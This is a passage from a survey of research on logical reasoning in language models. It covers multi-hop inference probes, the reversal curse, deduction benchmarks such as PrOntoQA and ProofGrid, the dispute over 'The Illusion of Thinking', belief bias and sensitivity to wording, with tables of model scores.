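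The experiment does not show how a network determines whether an argument is valid. Bertolazzi and colleagues calculated the validity direction from the model's own answers, right or wrong, and steering had almost no effect in early layers, so the direction may encode an answer the network has already computed. The overlap between the two directions cannot fully explain the bias, because written reasoning cut the bias sharply without making the directions less similar. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises, but they have not tested this.

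### Following an inference through the network

Researchers can test whether a model works through intermediate steps by asking a question that involves them. To name the province that contains the capital of the country with a certain flag, a model can first identify the country, then its capital, then the province. If it does, changing its internal representation of the country should change the answer. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tried this on a model that handles both pictures and text. With a Canadian flag in the picture, altering the components related to the country changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". The same kind of change failed on a question about the code of an airport serving the capital.

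*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies models that carry out intermediate steps as internal vectors instead of writing them in words. The researchers paired problems that had the same last input but different intermediate results, and therefore different answers. They then copied the network's activity from the second problem into its run on the first. Copying at the start of the internal steps changed the answer in 98.7 per cent of cases, and in 90.1 per cent the model gave the second problem's answer. This is strong evidence that the intermediate result helps to cause the answer. By the fifth internal step, copying produced the second problem's answer in only 0.5 per cent of cases, so the intermediate result no longer affects the answer mainly through the later steps.

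Ordinary language models can also learn to take both steps without writing out the intermediate result. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that trained models looked up one entity after another as the question passed through their layers, but needed a lot of training data to learn this. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for the point where the first step ends, using the "logit lens", which shows which token a network would favour if it stopped at a given layer. In the model it studied, the intermediate entity had a high probability by layer 5, where the second step began.

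General training may not produce this ability until a model is quite large. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models on ordinary text and asked them for a person's year of birth, which they could work out only through another person born in the same year. Most models did little better than guessing. Only the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text, showed signs of taking both steps unaided, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Larger models may do much better, and any model can avoid the problem by writing down the other person's name first.

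The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how Brinkmann and colleagues studied simple deduction in a small network trained to find paths through a tree. Using probes and interventions, they identified "deduction heads", which move information one level up the tree in each of several successive layers. If each link in the tree stands for a conditional, this resembles applying modus ponens repeatedly. But they trained the network only on trees, so a general language model may work differently.

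*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how general-purpose language models solve problems with "and", "or" and "if". It finds that the network uses the facts stated in the prompt well after first encoding them, in its middle layers and, for two-step problems, again in its late layers. A logic solver also returns to its premises, but it applies the same rule every time, which nobody has shown these networks do.

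The evidence counts against the strong version of premise 3, that networks contain nothing that works like inference. It is much weaker evidence that they contain a general system. Most of the studies deal with short problems of one type, and the mechanisms they describe can fail or mix validity with plausibility.

### "A is B" and "B is A"

The best-known evidence against a general system is the "reversal curse". Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that required "B is A". For example, a model that has learned "Alice's husband is Bob" cannot say who Bob's wife is (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*).

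The slogan "A is B" is misleading because swapping the two sides is often invalid. "Roses are flowers" does not entail "flowers are roses". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) states the problem more carefully. If A stands in some relation to B, a fair test checks whether the model can give B's inverse relation to A, such as "wife of" for "husband of". A model that swapped every sentence containing "is" would make the opposite mistake of drawing invalid inferences.

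The failure also involves recalling facts from training. Berglund and colleagues noted that models could reverse a statement when it appeared in the prompt. So the models could make the inference, but training on a fact did not make its consequences available for later questions. A database needs only one record of Alice and Bob's marriage to answer both who Alice's spouse is and who Bob's spouse is.

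One explanation, summarised in *DiffER* (2026), is that parts of the network work like a one-way dictionary that returns "Bob" for "Alice's husband" but not "Alice's husband" for "Bob". Training from left to right encourages this, because the network is trained to predict "Bob" from "Alice" and never the reverse. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, handle reversals better.

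Changes to training also help ordinary models. Ma and colleagues raised a one-billion-parameter model's success on reversed questions from nearly zero to 50 per cent by changing its training data. They also proved that even a single-layer network can learn to reverse facts from such data. The failure is therefore not inherent to next-token prediction.

But a model can answer in both directions without having learned that the two facts are the same. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two training methods that enable models to answer in both directions, and found that both work only if the model has to predict the first name as well as the second. Their probes suggested that the networks then store the forward and reverse facts as separate entries. If so, training added a second fact instead of a rule that derives it from the first.

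### Words and conclusions that come in degrees

Misra and Rayz (2021), in *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*, tested whether a network had learned anything like a membership function from text. They trained RoBERTa-large to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then gave it 13,410 sentence pairs. The first sentence in each pair gave a temperature, such as "It is 70 degrees in the living room", and the second called the place freezing, cold, cool, warm or hot. The pairs varied in temperature, unit and location.

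Given a living room at 70 degrees, with no unit specified, the model assigned a probability of 0.93 that "cool" followed, 0.90 for "warm", 0.71 for "hot" and 0.002 for "cold". Higher temperatures tended to raise the scores for "warm" and "hot", though the results were noisy. The scores for "hot" were roughly the square of those for "warm". Zadeh had proposed squaring as the fuzzy meaning of "very", which would make "hot" about the same as "very warm". The pattern did not hold for the cold words, and at 50 degrees Celsius the model gave "cold" a higher score than "hot".

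These scores are probabilities that the model assigns to the label "entailment", and Misra and Rayz stress that they are not membership values. A score of 0.71 for "hot" could reflect the degree to which a 70-degree room is hot, or the model's uncertainty about what people would say or about the unit.

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) studies conclusions that are likely but not certain. Its dataset, ProbCopa, contains 210 pairs of sentences, each a premise and a possible conclusion. For example, "A drought occurred in the region" is paired once with "The crops perished" and once with "The water became contaminated". Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each conclusion was, from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each rated every pair 30 times.

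People used the whole scale, and a new group's average ratings of 30 of the pairs correlated at 0.98 with the originals. The models agreed with people about very likely and very unlikely conclusions but rarely gave ratings near the middle, though GPT-5 did so more than the others. The models' ratings also varied much less than people's, and Gemini 3's varied less on every pair. Raising the sampling temperature did not produce human-like variation, nor did telling the models to answer as different people. Making them reason for longer did not significantly change their median ratings on the 30 pairs tested.

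The comparison of spreads is a little unfair, since one person rating the same pair 30 times would probably vary less than 30 different people. The lack of middling ratings is harder to dismiss, because the models did consider alternatives before choosing a high or low number. In a sample of 100 written reasoning chains, 90 mentioned other things that might have happened.

ProbCopa measures uncertainty about events that either happened or didn't, such as crops perishing, so Kamath and colleagues' results do not show whether models treat vague words as matters of degree. Misra and Rayz's experiment comes closer, as does the finding that 19 models rank words like "unlikely" much as people do. Models have something like fuzzy semantics in the loose sense that their use of "warm" changes gradually with the temperature. But nobody has shown that they have degrees of truth as distinct from degrees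 of confidence, or that they combine degrees by any consistent rule.

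## How far language models can carry a chain of deduction

A mechanism that handles one or two steps of inference may fail over ten or fifty. Researchers test this by giving a model problems with known answers and varying the depth, the number of inference steps a problem requires.

### How deduction tests work

BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes puzzles about the order of three, five or seven objects. The clues might be that the red book is to the left of the green one and that the blue book comes last, and the model has to pick the true statement from a list. Three objects can stand in 6 orders, five in 120 and seven in 5,040.

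In grid puzzles, such as those in the ZebraLogic test, each person in a row of houses has a different pet, drink and job, and the clues leave only one possible arrangement. With three houses and three features there are 6³ = 216 arrangements to choose from, and with six of each there are 720⁶, or about 140 million billion.

PrOntoQA tests something narrower, which is whether a model can follow a chain of rules. It is a program that generates new problems on demand, so a model is unlikely to have met them in training. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, list three settings that a researcher can change: the number of steps, whether the statements are true in the real world, and whether there are distractors, which are statements that the answer doesn't need. A short item in this style, with invented words, might read:

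> Every dax is a wug. Every wug is a fep. No fep is blue. Rex is a dax. True or false: Rex is blue.

The answer takes three steps:

1. Rex is a dax and every dax is a wug, so Rex is a wug.
2. Every wug is a fep, so Rex is a fep.
3. No fep is blue, so Rex is not blue, and the statement is false.

Each step applies a general rule to Rex, using universal elimination and modus ponens. To raise the depth to four, we can replace "no fep is blue" with "every fep is a lorp" and "no lorp is blue". We can also add distractors, such as "every wug is a zeb", which leads to a true but useless conclusion about Rex. "Every tove is blue" is more likely to mislead because it mentions the right colour, but nothing implies that Rex is a tove. Shuffling the sentences prevents a model from following the chain in the order it is written.

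A model that guesses will get half of these questions right, and one that reasons badly may do better. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) cites 2024 work by Nguyen and colleagues, who found that models' answers were right about 16 percentage points more often than their written reasoning. It also cites 2025 work by Mahdavi and colleagues, who checked models' solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems by hand. When OpenAI's o1 reached the correct final answer, its whole solution was correct only 12.5 per cent of the time.

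Most tests are also shallow. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare 33 sets of reasoning problems, including their own, ProofGrid. They could give a depth for 11 of the others, and none of those 11 goes beyond eight steps.

### What small errors do to long chains

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. It then completes a chain of n steps correctly with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.98, it completes 10 steps correctly 82 per cent of the time but 50 steps only 36 per cent of the time. Its chance of success falls to one half at about 34 steps. That length rises to about 69 steps if p is 0.99 and to about 693 if p is 0.999.

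This calculation is one way to make precise d'Avila Garcez's worry that errors accumulate when a model writes out its reasoning, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the model never corrects itself. Suppose the model checks every step, catches nine out of ten mistakes, tries again after each one it catches, and never rejects a correct step. The probability that a step ends up wrong is then 0.02 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.02 × 0.9), or about 0.002, where the division accounts for repeated attempts. The model now completes 50 steps without error 90 per cent of the time, and the length at which it has an even chance of success rises from 34 steps to about 340.

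Real checking will usually help less than this, because the errors aren't independent. A model that misreads "no fep is blue" as "every fep is blue" may well misread it again when it checks.

Backtracking also matters because a hard proof offers many valid steps at each point, and most of them lead nowhere. Such a step isn't an error in the sense used in the calculation, and it does no harm if the model notices and tries another. So the success rate also depends on how well the model searches, which a single probability per step doesn't capture.

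### From "GPT-4 can't reason" to near-perfect scores

In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March that year, on 21 problems. He made up most of them so that the model could not have memorised the answers, and he examined its explanations as well as its answers. GPT-4 solved none of the problems, and Arkoudas concluded that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning".

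One objection is that people make mistakes too. Arkoudas replied that careful people correct their slips when someone points them out, whereas GPT-4's mistakes persisted and showed that it lacked basic concepts such as entailment. He would conclude that a person who consistently made the same mistakes couldn't reason, however many other problems they had solved.

This reply is too strong. Twenty-one problems chosen by one critic can show that a model has serious weaknesses, but not how often it fails on other problems. McGinness and Baumgartner found in December 2023 that GPT-4 did well on short chains. Arkoudas himself limited his conclusion to GPT-4. He thought it implausible that a language model could come to reason as well as an average engineer, but didn't think anyone could rule it out without testing particular models.

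In late 2024 he and Batzoglou began work on ProofGrid, a new set of tests, and worried that even its easiest tasks would be too hard for language models. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, wrote correct proofs for 15 per cent of the simplest problems. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro later did so for 99 per cent.

McGinness and Baumgartner tested models from the period in between on the hardest form of PrOntoQA, which includes false statements and distractors. They gave each model 100 problems at each depth from one to three. They also varied the prompt, giving either no advice, a worked example, or instructions for a strategy used by automated theorem provers, such as starting from the facts and deriving new ones until the answer appears.

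McGinness and Baumgartner found that in August 2024 no leading model was significantly better than GPT-4 had been in December 2023, except when the prompt gave no advice. They attributed the exception to newer models writing out their reasoning without being asked. Without advice, GPT-4 wrote about two tokens, usually just "True" or "False", while GPT-4o wrote about 300. They concluded that the models' ability to reason had otherwise stalled.

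McGinness and Baumgartner then tested reasoning models in June 2025 (*Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, 2025). The table gives the percentage of correct answers from both periods and from 2023.

| Model | Tested | No advice | Worked example | Start from the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | December 2023 | 83 | 94 | 95 |
| **GPT-4o** | August 2024 | 93 | 93 | 95 |
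| **Claude 3 Opus** | August 2024 | 83 | 85 | 97 |
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | August 2024 | 73 | 92 | 98 |
| **DeepSeek R1** | June 2025 | 94 | 92 | 97 |
| **o3** | June 2025 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | June 2025 | 99 | 99 | 100 |

The test itself partly caused the stall. GPT-4 already scored between 94 and 99 per cent with a worked example or a strategy, so later models had little room to improve on problems of at most three steps. The nine-month period was also short. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, just after the second round of tests. McGinness and Baumgartner first saw o1 as further evidence that gains would come from prompting, but in the later paper they described training models to think before answering as a paradigm shift.

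They also checked whether the models followed the strategy in the prompt. When they told GPT-4 to start from the question and work backwards, 99 per cent of its answers were right, but only 46 per cent of those right answers had their steps in the required order. By 2025 the best models followed instructions much better. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to start from the facts, 99 per cent of its right answers had their steps in the required order.

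### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that need far more than three steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

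McGinness and Baumgartner describe the main result as a breakdown in accuracy once a puzzle passes a certain complexity. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, even though the puzzles were getting harder. Giving the models the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the breakdown.

We should expect accuracy to fall suddenly as discs are added, even if a model understands the puzzle perfectly but sometimes slips, because each disc doubles the length of the solution. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.999 and never corrects itself will solve the five-disc puzzle 97 per cent of the time, the ten-disc puzzle 36 per cent and the fifteen-disc puzzle practically never.

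Alex Lawsen raised two further objections in his reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. A full list of moves for the largest puzzles would not fit within the models' output limits, and some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Lawsen also reported that models did well when he asked for a short program that would print the moves, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

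Arkoudas and Batzoglou have a similar complaint about the Tower of Hanoi. Its solution repeats a fixed pattern, so a long solution tests bookkeeping more than reasoning. When a model fails near its output limit, we also can't easily tell why.

The output limit does not explain all the failures, though. At around ten tokens per move, the ten-disc solution takes only about 10,000 tokens, which the models had room to write. The Apple study therefore showed that models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures, but not that their reasoning was an illusion, since a person who loses track after several hundred moves may still understand the puzzle.

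Later work showed that error correction can keep language models accurate over very long chains of steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, from November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their system prompted a language model separately for each move and chose the move by a vote among several answers. But the researchers supplied the strategy, so the models only had to apply it correctly at each move.

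### ProofGrid

ProofGrid tests whether a model can find a chain of deductions as well as carry it out. In its 15 tasks, a model writes a proof, checks one, restores hidden parts of one, or fills a gap. The problems, which are at most a few pages long, use bare symbols, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. A program checks the model's work, so a correct conclusion gets no credit if the proof is wrong.

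One of the easier items, for example, has eight premises, and the goal is to prove A8. The researchers disguised several of the premises by rewriting them in an equivalent form.

| Premise as given | What it amounts to | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A1 | A1 |
| If not A2, then not A1 | If A1, then A2 | A2 |
| If A2, then A3 | If A2, then A3 | A3 |
| If not A4, then not A3 | If A3, then A4 | A4 |
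| If not A5, then not A4 | If A4, then A5 | A5 |
| If not A6, then not A2 or not A5 | If A2 and A5, then A6 | A6 |
| If A6 and not A7, then not A3 or not A2 | If A2, A3 and A6, then A7 | A7 |
| If A2, A3, A4, A6, A7 and not A8, then not A1 | If A1, A2, A3, A4, A6 and A7, then A8 | A8 |

The proof takes eight steps. A2 to A7 take one each, and A8 takes two because ProofGrid allows a step to cite at most five formulas. Without that limit, a model could cite all the premises and declare that the conclusion follows.

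Arkoudas and Batzoglou define the depth of a proof as the length of the longest path from a premise to the end. The eight-step proof has a depth of 7. Vampire, an automated theorem prover, found a more roundabout proof by contradiction with a depth of 12. GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4 all found the shorter proof. Depth is therefore a property of a particular proof, and a problem may have a much shallower proof than the one its designers started from.

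Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models. These are the percentages that six of them got right on five of the tasks.

| Task | o3-mini | o3 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Write simple proofs** | 41 | 80 | 92 | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| **Check simple proofs** | 68 | 82 | 86 | 92 | 92 | 94 |
| **Check chains of equations** | 25 | 58 | 69 | 71 | 75 | 93 |
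| **Fill gaps in chains of equations** | 5 | 32 | 49 | 41 | 61 | 82 |
| **Write hard proofs** | 3 | 22 | 37 | 44 | 53 | 72 |

To get credit on the checking tasks, a model must locate and explain the first error in a bad proof. For chains of equations, it must also justify every step of a good one. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 71 per cent on chains of equations under these rules, but 99 per cent if it only has to say whether the chain is correct. Some of that difference is bookkeeping, because a full answer must give the exact position of every term that changes. But the difference still shows how much a yes-or-no test can overstate what a model has worked out.

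### Following entailment better than rules

The scores for writing simple proofs come from a lenient checker that repairs small mistakes, such as a missing bracket or confusing two closely related rules, as long as the step is logically sound. Under a strict checker, GPT-5.2 falls from 98 to 84 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 94 to 60. The largest drops are among models with middling scores, which often find the right approach to a proof but can't write it down correctly.

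GPT-5.2 made a mistake on one problem that the lenient checker accepts. The model had to derive "A and B" from B and "B if and only if A". It needed "if B, then A", which follows from the second premise, but it cited the rule that yields "if A, then B", even though the prompt had stated that rule and given examples of it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that models understand the purpose of a rule better than they understand how it works.

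This complicates the argument that language models are unreliable because they lack explicit rules. The models here were given explicit rules, but as with Carroll's Tortoise, stating a rule did not guarantee that they would apply it. They were better at judging what followed than at applying the rules as written. A solver, by contrast, applies its rules perfectly without any grasp of what they are for.

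Some of the mistakes were logical rather than clerical. On one problem, GPT-5 planned to prove A, the harder part of the goal, from "not C or A", which doesn't entail A, and it gave A little attention. As models improve, logical mistakes make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

The hard proofs avoid the difficulty with named rules by using a language with a single general step, "this follows from these", which the checker accepts whenever the conclusion does follow. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 72 per cent on these problems therefore mostly measures whether it can find a proof.

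### Length is only part of the difficulty

In the gap-filling task, a model receives the beginning and end of a chain of equations and must supply the missing middle. The gaps average nearly 12 steps, and the longest is 31. Gemini 3.1 Pro filled 82 per cent of the gaps correctly. If every gap had the average length, the simple error model would imply that Gemini got each step right with probability 0.983 and would fill 23-step gaps correctly 68 per cent of the time.

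Accuracy falls as the gaps get longer, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe the drop as drastic even for the strongest models. Accuracy also falls when a problem has more equations to choose from, even if the gap stays short. When the gap is long and there are many equations, accuracy across all 24 models is close to zero.

A fixed chance of getting each step right cannot explain this, because extra equations make the right next step harder to find without making the chain longer. If they lower the chance of a correct step from 0.98 to 0.90, success over 12 steps falls from 78 to 28 per cent. Distractors and depth therefore multiply each other's effects. Some individual results are much better than the averages suggest. Gemini 3 Pro's longest correct chain had 35 steps and filled a 23-step gap in a problem with 46 equations.

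The hard proofs give stronger evidence that length alone doesn't determine difficulty. The best models solved nearly all the problems with long chains of implications, like the A1 to A8 example but often larger. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved every problem in a family with many assumptions nested inside each other. No model reached 40 per cent on a family of problems that encode simple facts about counting, even though many of the easier problems are larger than these.

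Another difficult family of problems depends on whether numbers are odd or even. Each handshake at a party involves two people, so if we add up how many hands each person shook, the total must be even. An odd number of people therefore can't have shaken an odd number of hands while everyone else shook an even number. ProofGrid gives a model only many "and", "or" and "not" formulas about what amount to individual handshakes. Every small group of formulas is consistent, and the contradiction appears only when the model combines them all.

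Explicit rules are not enough to make these problems easy. Resolution, a standard method in automated provers, combines two formulas at a time, and its shortest proofs for some of these problems grow exponentially with problem size. A person who spots the handshake argument can skip that work. Like resolution, the models that fail here handle local inferences well but have trouble with a fact about the whole problem.

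### Whether models know when they are wrong

Self-correction only helps if a model can recognise its mistakes. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write a proof containing a bad step and then reject the same step when given that step alone. This inconsistency is common even among the best models, but it also suggests that some errors are correctable, because the model can judge the step correctly in isolation.

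In the gap-filling task, models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and most were far too confident. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly declared more than 150 of the 200 gaps impossible to fill, typically with a confidence of 4, when only 7 were. GPT-5.2's ratings of 5 were much more reliable. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took a 5 to mean a 95 per cent chance of being right, and GPT-5.2's accuracy at that rating was within one percentage point of that figure. Its lower ratings were less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro filled more gaps correctly than GPT-5.2, but its ratings of 5 matched its accuracy less closely.

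For someone using a model's deductions, these ratings may matter as much as the average score. If a model is right 61 per cent of the time but can identify its reliable answers, it can pass the rest to a person or a program, whereas every answer needs checking if a model is right 82 per cent of the time but sounds equally sure of everything.

### Models released later in 2026

The ProofGrid scores date from the spring of 2026. Developers have released stronger models since, so the scores are best read as a lower bound on what models can do now, especially as the top score on the hard proofs had already risen from 53 per cent with GPT-5.2 to 72 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. AI systems have since proved long-standing mathematical conjectures, with proofs checked in Lean, so the best systems can now sustain far longer deductions than any in PrOntoQA.

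Such results show what a system can achieve at its best, not how often it succeeds. Vals AI's *ProofBench* measures how often models succeed at writing proofs in Lean for a fixed set of problems. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, describes the problems as graduate-level mathematics. A proof with a single bad step fails the checker and gets no partial credit. Unlike ProofGrid scores, ProofBench scores also depend on knowledge of mathematics and of Lean, so a low score need not mean that a model reasons badly.

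## Logical form or familiar wording

A high score on a test of deduction can mislead too, because a model may have seen a similar problem in training and remembered the answer. Researchers can check for this because validity depends only on form. Replacing "dax" with "dog", writing an odd symbol for "implies" or swapping two premises doesn't change whether an argument is valid. If such a change lowers a model's score, something besides the form was affecting its answers. The opposite check keeps the wording of a well-known problem and changes its logic. A model that relies on the wording will give the original problem's answer.

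### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

People don't judge arguments by form alone either. They are often swayed by whether the conclusion is believable, an effect that Evans, Barston and Pollard studied in 1983 and that psychologists call belief bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the broader term "content effect" and reports the same problem in language models. When a conclusion contradicts what the models have learned, they treat a valid argument as flawed.

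To measure the effect, researchers need arguments in which validity and believability vary separately. "All mammals can fly; all whales are mammals; so all whales can fly" is valid but has an absurd conclusion. "All flowers need water; all roses need water; so all roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition with 960 syllogisms, balanced across the four combinations of valid or invalid with believable or unbelievable. The organisers divide a system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + c), where c is the size of its content effect. If a system ignores believability, c is 0 and the score equals its accuracy. A c of 1 lowers the score by about 41 per cent.

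The models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested showed the human pattern. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that the models it tested judged formal validity much better than plausibility. These results are compatible, because a model can judge validity well overall and still do worse when the conclusion is false.

### A spade in place of an arrow

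In *An in-depth human study of the mathematical reasoning abilities*, Dias-Alexiou, Marrese-Taylor and Matsuo (2025) asked five models for two textbook proofs in propositional logic, first with the usual arrow for "implies" and then with a spade, ♠, in its place.

One task was to prove (¬P ∨ Q) → (P → Q), or "if not-P or Q, then P implies Q". The proof needs three axioms. The first is ¬P → (P → Q), and the second is Q → (P → Q). The third is that if A and B each imply C, then "A or B" implies C. Applying modus ponens twice completes the proof. When the spade replaces the arrow, the first axiom becomes ¬P ♠ (P ♠ Q), and the proof is otherwise the same. The prompt supplied the axioms and modus ponens, so a model could work out how to use the spade without having seen it before.

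The models received either a full list of 14 axioms or only the two or three they needed. The table gives the percentage of steps in a reference proof that each model produced and applied correctly.

| Model | Needed axioms, arrow | Needed axioms, spade | All axioms, arrow | All axioms, spade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3 Opus** | 87 | 72 | 67 | 33 |
| **GPT-3.5** | 30 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
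| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The fifth model, Gemma 2 9B, usually gave no proof. Only Claude 3 Opus was good enough at the original task for the comparison to mean much. Replacing the arrow with a spade hurt its performance most when it had to choose among 14 axioms, so the familiar arrow probably helped it find the right axioms as well as apply them.

Remembering the training data didn't always help. With the full list and the arrow, only half of GPT-3.5's outputs contained a proof that kept to the supplied axioms and rules, compared with all of them when the spade replaced the arrow. Dias-Alexiou and colleagues suggest that the strange symbol made the models less likely to bring in material from training.

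The experiment was small, with each percentage based on six outputs, all marked by one of the researchers. A valid proof by another route could also lose marks. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. Later models' near-perfect scores on ProofGrid's simple proofs don't settle the matter, because those proofs use unfamiliar combinations of letters but ordinary logical symbols.

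*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on reasoning models, but changed the names in a formula and kept its logical symbols. The model had to pick the formula's negation from four options. With formulas nested up to 12 levels deep, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent when the names were single letters and 62 per cent when they were random strings of 20 characters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 80 to 62 per cent, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82 per cent on both. With only four levels, o1 and Claude did no worse on the random strings. Some of the errors occurred because models shortened the strings to single letters and made copying mistakes.

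### Famous puzzles made trivial

In one well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The problem is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For two counts to both reach 0, their starting difference must be divisible by 3, and here the differences are 2, 2 and 4.

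Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, so all 47 can end up maroon. They made similar small edits to 97 famous puzzles and called the results "unpuzzles". Every model they tested did worse on these easier versions than on the originals. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79 to 18 per cent, and even o3, the best model on the unpuzzles, fell from 88 to 74.

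The easy versions might have been confusing in themselves, so these figures alone don't show that the models were remembering the originals. Malek and colleagues therefore added a third version of 64 of the puzzles, with the same easy logic in a new setting. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, new setting |
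|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| **o1** | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| **DeepSeek R1** | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| **o3** | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model did better in the new setting, which is good evidence that the familiar wording caused some of the errors. The change recovered most of GPT-4o's lost performance but only a third of o1's, perhaps because fans who change teams in pairs still resemble the chameleons closely enough to trigger the old solution. On these 64 puzzles, o3 did slightly better on the easy version than on the famous one.

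Annotators also read the solutions. Of o1's 97 answers to the unpuzzles, 38 contained material that belonged to the original puzzle, and 22 of those reached a wrong answer by following the old solution almost exactly. Some of the correct answers were also poorly reasoned. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 showed that the old proof of impossibility no longer worked and concluded that the answer was yes, but the failure of that proof doesn't show that the outcome is possible.

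A chatbot might reasonably treat a changed version of a famous puzzle as a typo and answer the original. That would excuse some of these answers if the models had pointed out the change, but sometimes they didn't.

### Errors that a theory of human reasoning predicts

Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites data in which about 60 per cent of people think it follows that Mary has an ace. It doesn't follow, because John might have a queen and another player a jack, while Sally just happens to have a king.

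The erotetic theory of reasoning ("erotetic" means "to do with questions") says people make this mistake because they answer a question too soon. They treat the first premise as a question about which of two possibilities is true, take the king as a sign of the first, and forget the second. The theory has a precise formal version, so a program can work out which fallacy it predicts for a given problem.

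Richardson and colleagues used such a program to generate 383 problems, each with a predicted fallacy. They gave the problems invented settings such as alchemy and psychic powers, so that knowledge of the world wouldn't help. They then asked 38 models what, if anything, followed from each problem. A second program checked whether each answer followed from the premises.

On average, the models were right 40.6 per cent of the time, with a range from 18.6 to 91.7. Richardson and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. These ratings had almost no correlation with the percentage of correct answers (0.004). But higher-rated models tended to have a larger share of errors that matched the predicted fallacy, with a rank correlation of 0.36. This relationship is modest and accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation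 in rank.

Better models may still reason better. ProofGrid, which rewards complete proofs, shows large gains from one generation to the next. Richardson and colleagues used a program to select problems that a human-like reasoner should get wrong. Their published prompts told the models to answer immediately, and reasoning models could use only 2,400 tokens for thinking. A cautious model has an advantage on the 383 problems, because replying that nothing definite follows avoids the fallacy. The strongest models tested were from early 2025, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to be excluded because the researchers' software couldn't interpret enough of its answers.

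The order of the premises also mattered, although it makes no difference in classical logic. Girotto, Mazzocco and Tasso reported an order effect in people in 1997. When Richardson and colleagues reversed the premises, half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies and 68 per cent of GPT-4.5's became correct answers. Some of those answers might have changed on a second attempt anyway, but fallacies became significantly less common for 27 of the 38 models.

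In one example, Gemma 2 9B read "either A or B" followed by "either A or not A", and concluded A. The second premise is always true, so it doesn't support A. With the premises reversed, the model replied that it couldn't conclude anything definite about A, but the reversed problem also had a different setting. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* cites a 2024 finding that even the largest of Google's PaLM 2 models were sensitive to the order of the variables in a syllogism.

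### Does "all" imply "some"?

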